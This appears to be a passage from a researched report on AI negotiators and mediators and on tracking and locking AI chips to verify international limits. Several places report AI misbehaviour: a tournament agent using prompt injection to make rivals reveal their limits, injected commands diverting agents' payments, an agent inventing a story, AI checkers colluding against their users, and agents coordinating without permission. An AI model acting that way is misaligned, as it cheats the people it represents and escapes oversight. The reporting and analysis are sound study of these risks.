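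Participants may also want to keep their code secret. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms hide how their algorithms work because trading is largely zero-sum. A state's bargaining program would contain the lowest offer it was willing to accept, and a rival who read the program could offer exactly that. A state might therefore refuse to reveal its program even if it intended to cooperate, as with the inspections Coe and Vaynman studied.

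States might settle for showing each other part of a program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model this by giving each program the probabilities of facing different opponents instead of its opponent's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, which used simple programs rather than language models, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread.

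Duclaux and colleagues see this finding partly as a warning. Developers sometimes use one AI system to check another, and if the two can read each other well enough, they may cooperate against the people relying on the check. Similarly, two states with programs that can read each other could keep a promise to divide the territory of a third state that has no program in the game.

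## AI systems as negotiators and mediators

Programs that read each other's code can hold two players to a bargain, but someone has to find the bargain first. Language models can look for one in ordinary language, without seeing each other's code. They could make it much easier to consult everyone a deal affects, and they could act as neutral go-betweens, hearing secrets that the parties would never tell one another. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI agents as mediators and negotiators, mostly over small stakes such as used furniture and restaurant orders. The agents often find good deals, but simple tricks work on some of them, and people may not notice when their agent gets them a worse price.

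### The cost of finding a deal

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's legal rights were clear, the people affected by a nuisance would always negotiate an efficient outcome, and the law would determine only who paid whom.

Suppose a workshop can earn $3,000 by working nights for a month, which would keep 40 households awake. Each household would pay up to $100 for quiet, or $4,000 in total. Any payment to the workshop between $3,000 and $4,000 would leave everyone better off, with a total gain of $1,000. But if agreeing terms costs each household $30 worth of time, bargaining costs $1,200, which is more than the deal would gain. If an AI agent can settle each household's terms for $1, bargaining costs $40 and leaves $960 to share.

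A mediator also reduces the number of conversations. The workshop and the 40 households would need 820 conversations to talk in pairs, but only 41 through a mediator.

Easier bargaining doesn't stop free-riding, however. A household can claim not to mind the noise, pay nothing, and still benefit if the others pay the workshop to be quiet.

### How the tools would work

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines several AI tools for reaching and keeping agreements, including fast facilitation for groups, automated negotiation, cheap arbitration and confidential monitoring.

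An AI facilitator would interview each member of a group privately, map where they agreed and disagreed, and draft a proposal. Members would approve it or object, and the facilitator would revise it. More important decisions would go through more rounds. The designers intend it for groups of three to 300 people.

In automated negotiation, each party would explain its wishes to its own AI delegate. The delegates would deal with a neutral mediator, which could receive confidential information from both sides without passing it on. Suppose two states dispute a fishing ground and a shipping route. One secretly cares little about the fishing ground, and the other secretly cares little about the route. Neither will admit this, because it would then get less in return for giving way. A mediator with this information from both sides could propose that the first state take the route and the second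 take the fishing ground.

Even a mediator that only announces whether a deal is possible reveals some information about each party's limit. If one party could keep asking, claiming a different limit each time, it could halve the range of the other side's possible limits with every answer. Ten answers would narrow a range of $1,000 to about $1. To prevent this, the mediator would have to restrict the number of attempts or hold each party to whatever it offered.

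In AI arbitration, the parties would confirm in advance that the adjudicator had understood their contract. In a dispute, it would gather documents, question both sides, explain its decision and release any money in escrow. A party could pay for a second review, or pay more for a human one. An AI adjudicator would supply the judgement that self-executing contracts lack, but it could enforce its decisions against a powerful state only through the money in escrow.

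Confidential monitoring resembles the structured transparency that Drexler proposed for checking a rival's weapons. An AI auditor would answer only agreed questions about one party's records, estimate how likely it was to have seen everything, and then delete the records. Such an inspection might have shown the United States whether Iraq had weapons programmes without revealing where Saddam Hussein slept. But an auditor with access only to records can miss a factory that keeps no records.

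The designers concede that high-stakes negotiation needs better security than anyone can provide today, and that nobody can yet verify that an AI adjudicator is neutral. Simple versions already exist. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview from the British research funding agency ARIA, the researcher Samuele Marro describes AI agents that negotiated contracts with each other and wrote them as smart contracts, though the interview doesn't give a success rate. He says that this enforcement cannot be undermined, but Ethereum's users did so in 2016 by reversing The DAO's losses.

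### A machine that drafts common ground

The best-known test of AI facilitation is that of the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member privately wrote a short opinion.

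One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft a revised set of statements for another vote.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length.

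In other groups, about two-thirds of participants preferred the revised statement to the original. They might have favoured it only because it came last, so the researchers also had the machine write revisions without seeing the criticisms. Participants ranked these lower. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after exchanging opinions without a mediator.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay, reports that the system wrote statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. After receiving the criticisms, the system tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. The essay also explains that rankings give people less reason to exaggerate than they would have if the mediator added up how strongly they felt.

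A lead of 56% to 44% over briefly trained members of the public is modest, although current language models are much more capable than the one in the experiment. The bigger limitation is that participants endorsing a paragraph about the voting age did not have to give anything up or keep a promise, and had little reason to lie about their opinions. States bargaining over weapons would have to make concessions and keep promises, and they would be strongly tempted to lie.

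### A tournament of negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for AI negotiators, and each negotiator faced all the others. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so an agent could concede one that was less important to its side in return for a gain on another.

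The first version of the study covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

Agents instructed to be warm and sympathetic reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, this gave them higher overall scores than colder agents, even though they got less from the deals they reached. Dominant agents took more from each deal but reduced its total value. The warm agents' results are more encouraging for rivals who would suffer badly if talks broke down, because warmth helped by avoiding deadlock.

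The agent that claimed the most value in the tournament cheated by using prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the model reading it obeys them. The commands made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than its revealed limit, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Opponents rated their dealings with it among the worst 4% in the tournament.

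Before making an offer, the overall winner worked through its own goals, the other side's likely priorities and the price at which it would walk away, and it kept this reasoning hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and created more joint value than almost any other agent, while still ranking in the 93rd percentile for the value it kept for itself.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the tournament compared instructions and could not show whether a stronger model would beat a weaker one. The success of prompt injection may also reflect that model's weaknesses more than those of AI negotiators in general.

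### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared different models in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for invented customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for orders. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer benefited only if the order met every requirement, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

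When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of search results lowered performance further. Increasing the list from three results to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

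Part of the reason is that agents hardly compared offers. Depending on the model, they chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time. A business in this market would gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its prices. If states' delegates behaved the same way, they would reward whoever made the first demand, as in a commitment race.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents, for example with fake awards, invented reviews or injected commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and injected commands often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. Newer models may have fewer of these weaknesses, but real cheats would learn from experience, which the simulated businesses did not do.

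### What a better agent is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told its AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on the office messaging system without human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

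Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the average price. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

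The employees did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

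Stronger models therefore did gain at the expense of weaker ones, but the trial took place under mild conditions. The employees exchanged goods only for deals made in the market where every agent ran on Opus, so nobody lost real money to a better agent. They were also volunteers dealing with colleagues, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

Other research also finds that stronger agents negotiate better deals, though the size of the advantage varies. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail price negotiations. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. People and language models achieved similar total gains, but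 the statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers that others often rejected. A state may therefore be able to build a tougher negotiator than a general language model.

A state that suspected its rival had a better AI negotiator would have good reason to keep using human diplomats. The two states could instead share a single AI mediator, so that neither had the stronger model, but they would first have to agree on who should build it.

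### The gains that bargaining cannot capture

Even perfect agents would face a limit that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item and cannot be sure that a trade would benefit both. If taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises the trade, no method of bargaining can ensure that they trade whenever both would benefit.

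Suppose someone is selling a bicycle. The lowest price the seller would accept, which economists call the seller's cost, could be anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. The same is true of the most the buyer would pay, and the two amounts are independent. The buyer submits a sealed bid, and the seller submits a sealed asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

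Both have a reason to shift their figures in their own favor. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of the bicycle's value to them plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two-thirds of their cost plus $25. The table shows three cases, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Possible gain | Buyer's bid | Seller's asking price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
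| $60 | $40 | $20 | $48 | $52 | No deal |
| $70 | $40 | $30 | $55 | $52 | Deal at $53 |
| $90 | $10 | $80 | $68 | $32 | Deal at $50 |

The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, a quarter of the range. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, self-financing method does better in this example.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is the value minus the cost. Positive values of *d* have a probability density of 1 − *d*, so the average gain available is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best method completes only the deals where *d* is at least 1/4, and these contribute 9/64. It therefore captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the available gains. The 44% of worthwhile deals that it misses are the least valuable.

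Outside money can raise this figure, but faster agents and cleverer mediators cannot, because the theorem covers every possible exchange of messages. For example, suppose the buyer pays whatever cost the seller states, and the seller receives whatever value the buyer states. Neither can then improve their own price by lying. With a value of $60 and a cost of $40, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60, and someone else must provide the missing $20.

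A singleton could make full efficiency possible by paying that subsidy out of taxes or by compelling people to take part. The theorem therefore shows a real advantage of central authority, though in this example it is only 16% of the gains.

### What verified disclosure could add

The theorem assumes that nobody can check what the buyer and seller claim. If a mediator could verify both sides' limits, it could set a price between them, and every worthwhile trade would take place. For example, if the buyer would pay at most $60 and the seller would accept no less than $40, the mediator could set the price at $50. The protected hardware that Stephenson and colleagues proposed for selling secrets is one way to let an AI agent examine evidence without leaking it.

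A side would find verification much less attractive if only its own limit were verified. If the mediator knew the seller's cost but had to take the buyer's word, it could guarantee every worthwhile trade only by setting the price at the seller's cost, which would leave the seller with no profit. Each side therefore has reason to insist that the other disclose too. Some disclosure might happen voluntarily, because a seller with unusually high costs would want to prove it, and a seller who stayed silent would then seem to have low costs.

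A company's records might show what a product costs to make, but no record shows exactly how much a household would pay for quiet or what a government would accept to avoid a war. A party could also lie to its own delegate, which would then repeat the lie without detecting it. Verified disclosure can bring bargaining closer to full efficiency when the parties' limits depend on physical facts, such as the size of a stockpile, but it helps less when those limits depend on what people want.

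Disclosure isn't always necessary. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is at least $60 and the seller's cost is at most $40, a fixed price of $50 works whatever the exact amounts. The huge gains Drexler expects from AI would make such a price easier to find. Deals with many contributors are harder. When 40 households have to pay for quiet together, each household's contribution rarely decides whether the deal succeeds, so each has a strong reason to understate what quiet is worth to it.

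### Whether the delegate serves its owner

The theorem also assumes that the people bargaining pursue their own interests, and an AI delegate may fail to pursue its owner's. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent bought it at a discount for $900. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another agent invented a story about moving into a new home.

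Some of these errors are easy to prevent. A payment system could cap spending at $500 whatever the agent decided, and an owner could approve each deal before it became binding. But approval is a weak safeguard when the owner can't tell a good deal from a bad one, and Anthropic's employees apparently couldn't.

AI delegates make secrets harder to protect, because a delegate that knows its owner's lowest acceptable offer can reveal it. Agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament did this when they obeyed commands hidden in an opponent's messages. A government could withhold its limit from its own delegate, but the delegate might then reject acceptable offers or agree to unacceptable ones.

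A delegate or mediator might also change what people want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A mediator this persuasive could bring two sides to agreement by finding a deal that suited both, or by talking one side into a bad deal. Tessler and colleagues concluded that bias in the Habermas Machine did not cause the changes of opinion they measured. Users of a commercial or government mediator would need the same assurance every time its developer updated the model.

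Agents may also cooperate with each other in ways their owners never approved. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents in a test had coordinated without permission. If two delegates did this in a negotiation, they could agree on terms that suited neither owner.

### Deals against everyone else

AI delegates that faithfully do what their owners want can still do harm if their owners want something harmful. The designers of these tools warn that companies could use them to fix prices, criminals to organise, and a small group to plot a coup. They also fear that people would become more selfish if automated deals replaced older forms of cooperation that reward consideration for others.

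Cartels often collapse because each member is tempted to undercut the others in secret. Confidential monitoring could expose cheating to the other members while hiding the cartel from the authorities. Plotters, by contrast, need to find allies without alerting an opponent. If a plotter has to sound out 20 officers, and each has a 5% chance of reporting the conversation, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A system that collected pledges secretly and revealed them only when enough people had joined would remove much of the protection this risk provides against plots. The same system would also help citizens organise against a dictator, since they too are afraid to speak first.

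The designers still think that careful work on some of these tools would do more good than harm, partly because they expect others to build them anyway. They see less danger in tools that work in the open, such as a facilitator whose proposals everyone can read. They have not shown that the benefits outweigh the harms, and they say the question needs more study.

Regulators could demand access to confidential mediators to look for cartels and plots. But a state would not confide its military secrets to a mediator that another government could inspect.

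## Tracking and locking AI chips

If two rival governments agreed to limit the AI systems they trained, each would want to check on the other, but neither would want to hand over its models. Most proposals for checking compliance rely on chips, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could count these chips today, and software can already locate them roughly. Researchers have also designed chips that would record the computations they run or block those that broke a rule, but nobody has built a version that could withstand a hostile state.

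### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the usual three-part case for regulating computing power. Large training runs use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. And people can count units of computing work.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so reaching that threshold would take about 290,000 chip-days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 29 days, 1,000 chips more than nine months, and 100 chips about eight years.

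The supply chain is also very narrow. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms produce the fast memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and could halt production if they lost track. In this respect AI chips are more like plutonium than the glass and batteries in Bostrom's "easy nukes".

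### Counting chips

The simplest check is a declared inventory. Each party lists its chips and where they are, and inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says states could begin this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, show how an inventory can miss chips. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had visited Megaspeed's 12 sites in three countries and found everything in place. According to Infobae's *Nvidia sabía* (2026), Bloomberg compared trade records with the list Nvidia had given the American government, and found that the list left out 50,000 chips sold through hardware partners. Nvidia replied that it had since found the missing equipment in other warehouses, but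 did not say how much or where. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China, and nobody faced charges when Infobae published its account.

Nvidia was also a poor choice of inspector, because Megaspeed was its customer. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on compliance with trade rules, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Inspectors working for a rival government would be more suspicious. But even if they counted every chip correctly, they wouldn't know from the count what the chips were doing. If inspectors came every three months, a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run between two visits without any chips leaving the building.

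### Timing a reply

A location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a random number to a chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a server's signal arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose a server in Singapore is checking a chip that should be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. A radio link could carry the signal at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km, which still rules out Hainan.

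The check can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because indirect cable routes and network equipment delay replies. A chip 100 km from the server might take 30 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it is within 3,000 km, an area that includes much of southern China. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest time, and using several servers can narrow the area further. The margin is small near a border. A server in Hanoi, roughly 150 km from China, would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip is not in China.

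A smuggler could not cheat by putting a relay beside the server, because the relay would have to pass the number to the real chip and wait for its signature. To fake the signature, the smuggler would need the chip's key, and Scher and Thiergart think protecting that key is the main security problem. Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

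A successful check proves that something holding the chip's key was near the server at that moment. It doesn't show who was using the chip, since a company in another country can rent it over the internet. If a smuggled chip's new owner keeps it offline, it never replies, so inspectors can tell that it is missing but not where it has gone.

### Measuring what chips do

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how much work the chips have done. The H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner trying to falsify the count. In a more secure design, small circuits spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that fell as the chip worked. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.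 Ansari doubts that circuits this small would have enough room for protection against attack.

Inspectors could instead measure electricity use and network traffic from outside. In one test that Ansari describes, software using these measurements identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work, and Scher and Thiergart expect disguised work to be much harder to identify.

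An operator could also split a large run into small ones. BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could in theory have passed as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. Inspectors therefore need to account for all of a data centre's work and show that the remaining time is too short for a forbidden run.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and inspectors can confirm how 90% of that time was used. The remaining 30,000 chip-days are far too few for a run of 10²⁵ operations but just enough for one of 10²⁴, a limit in one treaty proposal. Over a year, the unconfirmed 10% comes to 365,000 chip-days, which is enough for the larger run too.

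### Proving what was trained

Inspectors could confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, in a long series of small steps. Under a method Ansari credits to Yonadav Shavit, the chips would save the weights at intervals and record a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, so that the developer could not alter the copy later. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved copy, and check that it led to the next.

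This can take little computing. Suppose the record has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them. An inspector who repeats 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 0.6% of the computing that the original run took. If the developer falsified only ten intervals, the same sample would include one only about 6% of the time.

It is harder to decide where to repeat the work, since whoever runs the computer could copy the model. Shavit proposed using a cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A developer might also design code and data to pass a check that repeats only part of the work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

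Trusted execution environments might let the original chips prove what they had run without revealing the model. The H100 has one, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that existing versions could not cover work spread over many chips, which includes all large training runs.

### Chips that refuse

The strongest tools would prevent a breach. James Petrie and colleagues have designed one called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a second processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can count operations and block anything the agreed rules forbid. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

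A simpler lock would use licences that expire. In one scheme, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed until its owner got a new licence. Part of this idea is already in commercial use, since Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

A lock removes the delay between detection and response that worried the negotiators of the nuclear treaties. It also needs no outside report of a violation, unlike a self-executing contract that depends on whether a state has built a missile, because the forbidden act is computation, which the device can detect directly.

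But the device only measures operations. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might reliably confirm that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train and still not know whether it was safe. Developers can give a model new abilities by training it a little more or letting it compute for longer before it answers. They can also use a large model to teach a small one that stays under the limit.

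Anyone who owns a chip can try to break its lock in a laboratory, and states are better equipped to do this than smugglers. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Attacking chips one at a time would be impractical for a state that needed thousands of them, and inspectors could check a sample for signs of tampering. A weakness introduced during design or manufacturing would be much more serious, because every chip would share it. Locks also don't remove the need for inspectors, who can check for tampering only with the owner's consent.

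### How soon the tools could be ready

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. The table gives his ratings for the main ones.

| Tool | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now | Takes many staff and is not continuous |
| Checking location by software | Needs engineering | Protecting the keys |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
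| Proof of training | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Locks, including FlexHEG | Needs research | Resisting physical attack |
| Keys shared among governments | Speculative | No prototype or detailed design |

For metering, he cites an estimate that developing the chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four years. A programme that began in January 2027 would have enough chips in use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

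Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the tools need years of work, but they think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years. Engineers could then attach it to existing chips, so states would not have to wait for new chips to replace the old ones.

The studies also disagree about limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart favour limits that would, for example, let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still run models for users, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative, and cites a warning that they are becoming less useful. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and in one run the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.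 Nobody knows whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

Baker and colleagues are the most optimistic about the long run. They describe six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they believe any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. One layer is built into the chips. Two use external devices, which would tap the network or measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

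Only the three human layers are ready now, and nobody knows how well they would work. A small and loyal team would be less likely to produce a whistleblower, admit anything in an interview or leak to a spy, so the three layers would tend to miss the same violations. If each caught half of all violations, together they would catch less than the 87.5% expected if they were independent.

### Chips that nobody declared

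All the tools for monitoring chips depend on knowing that the chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They think the third will fail first. Inspectors who cannot tell what a known cluster is doing can still cut off its power as a last resort, but they can't do this to a cluster they haven't found.

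Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that would look out of place on a building its size. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test with public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, but none of the operators was trying to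 hide its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that made the effort might conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Whether small groups of chips are worth looking for depends on where the limit has to be. A container of 100 chips would need eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations, so it would hardly be worth finding, but it could reach 10²⁴ in under ten months. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires. If dangerous systems eventually needed only a container's worth of chips, inspectors would face the same difficulty as with the Soviet biological laboratories, which looked ordinary from outside.

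### The Chip Security Act

The United States has been trying to stop smugglers from taking its best chips to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on advanced chips abroad. The department could choose the mechanism, such as a location signal or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could move chips before an expected audit. She says nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice.

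Nvidia resisted the bill. In 2025 it told congressional staff that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool, according to former staff members in a Semafor report (repeated in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

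But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised tracking in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives said that of course they could do it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed the conversation.

Nvidia's own product is better evidence than Foster's memory. In December 2025, three months before the industry association's objection, the company presented Fleet Intelligence, which customers install to monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country the chips were in. Its use was optional at first, so this doesn't settle whether tracking would stop smugglers. Jacobs also notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software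 cannot switch a chip off.

Nvidia has since made the software compulsory for some customers. It began with cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no date for compliance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and announced no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the worldwide total that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

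By November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, although The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

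The act would help the government find diverted chips but would not let it disable them. Foster says he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to confirm it has a valid licence before it can connect.

### Who would hold the keys

Whoever issued those licences could decide which computers kept running. If the American government issued them, it could shut down chips in another country over an unrelated trade dispute, while its own companies trained AI models without restriction. Such a lock might slow China down, but it would give China no assurance about the United States. It would also encourage other countries to buy or build chips without locks. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules speed up the growth of the rival's chip industry.

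Rivals would accept a lock as mutual assurance only if it bound both of them and each believed that the other had hidden nothing in it. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need a reliable way to check whether a finished chip matches its published design. External devices may be easier to agree on, because both sides could examine them together and attach them to chips that neither trusts.

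They would then have to divide control. Suppose the United States and China each hold one key.

| Rule | What follows |
|---|---|
| Chips run only while both governments approve | Either can shut down the other's AI |
| Chips run until both governments order them to stop | A violator can refuse to stop |
| Chips run freely up to a limit, and both must approve anything above it | Either can block larger runs, but ordinary work continues |

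The second rule would give each side a veto over its own punishment, which the snapback in the Iran deal was designed to prevent. The third leaves the least room for blackmail, because existing services keep running after a refusal. It still needs a procedure for repairs. If both governments had to approve a software update, a quarrel could leave a known flaw unfixed, and if either could update the device alone, that government could also change the rules.

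Adding more governments removes the single veto, but if any three of five keyholders could approve a run, a country with two close allies could get its own runs approved. Giving all the keys to one international agency would avoid deadlock, but the agency would control everyone's most advanced computers, which is one of a singleton's powers. Ansari found no detailed design for shared control, and the proposals don't specify what should happen when a keyholder stops responding.

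A government could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and removing the devices. Its rivals would know at once and would have until it had working chips again to respond. Replacing the chips might take years if removing the devices destroyed them and the country could not make more. It would take much less time if the country had its own advanced chip factories, and experts disagree about how close China is to having them. According to some assessments Ansari reviewed, China is generations behind in key equipment, but according to another, Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

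## Proposals for an international agreement to pace AI development

Meters and locks on AI chips are useful only once governments have agreed on a limit to enforce. Since 2025, researchers, AI companies and their employees have proposed ways to slow AI development, ranging from a full draft treaty to a system of mutual threats. Governments have agreed to much less. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither accepted a limit on the systems it could build.

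### A race that rewards carelessness

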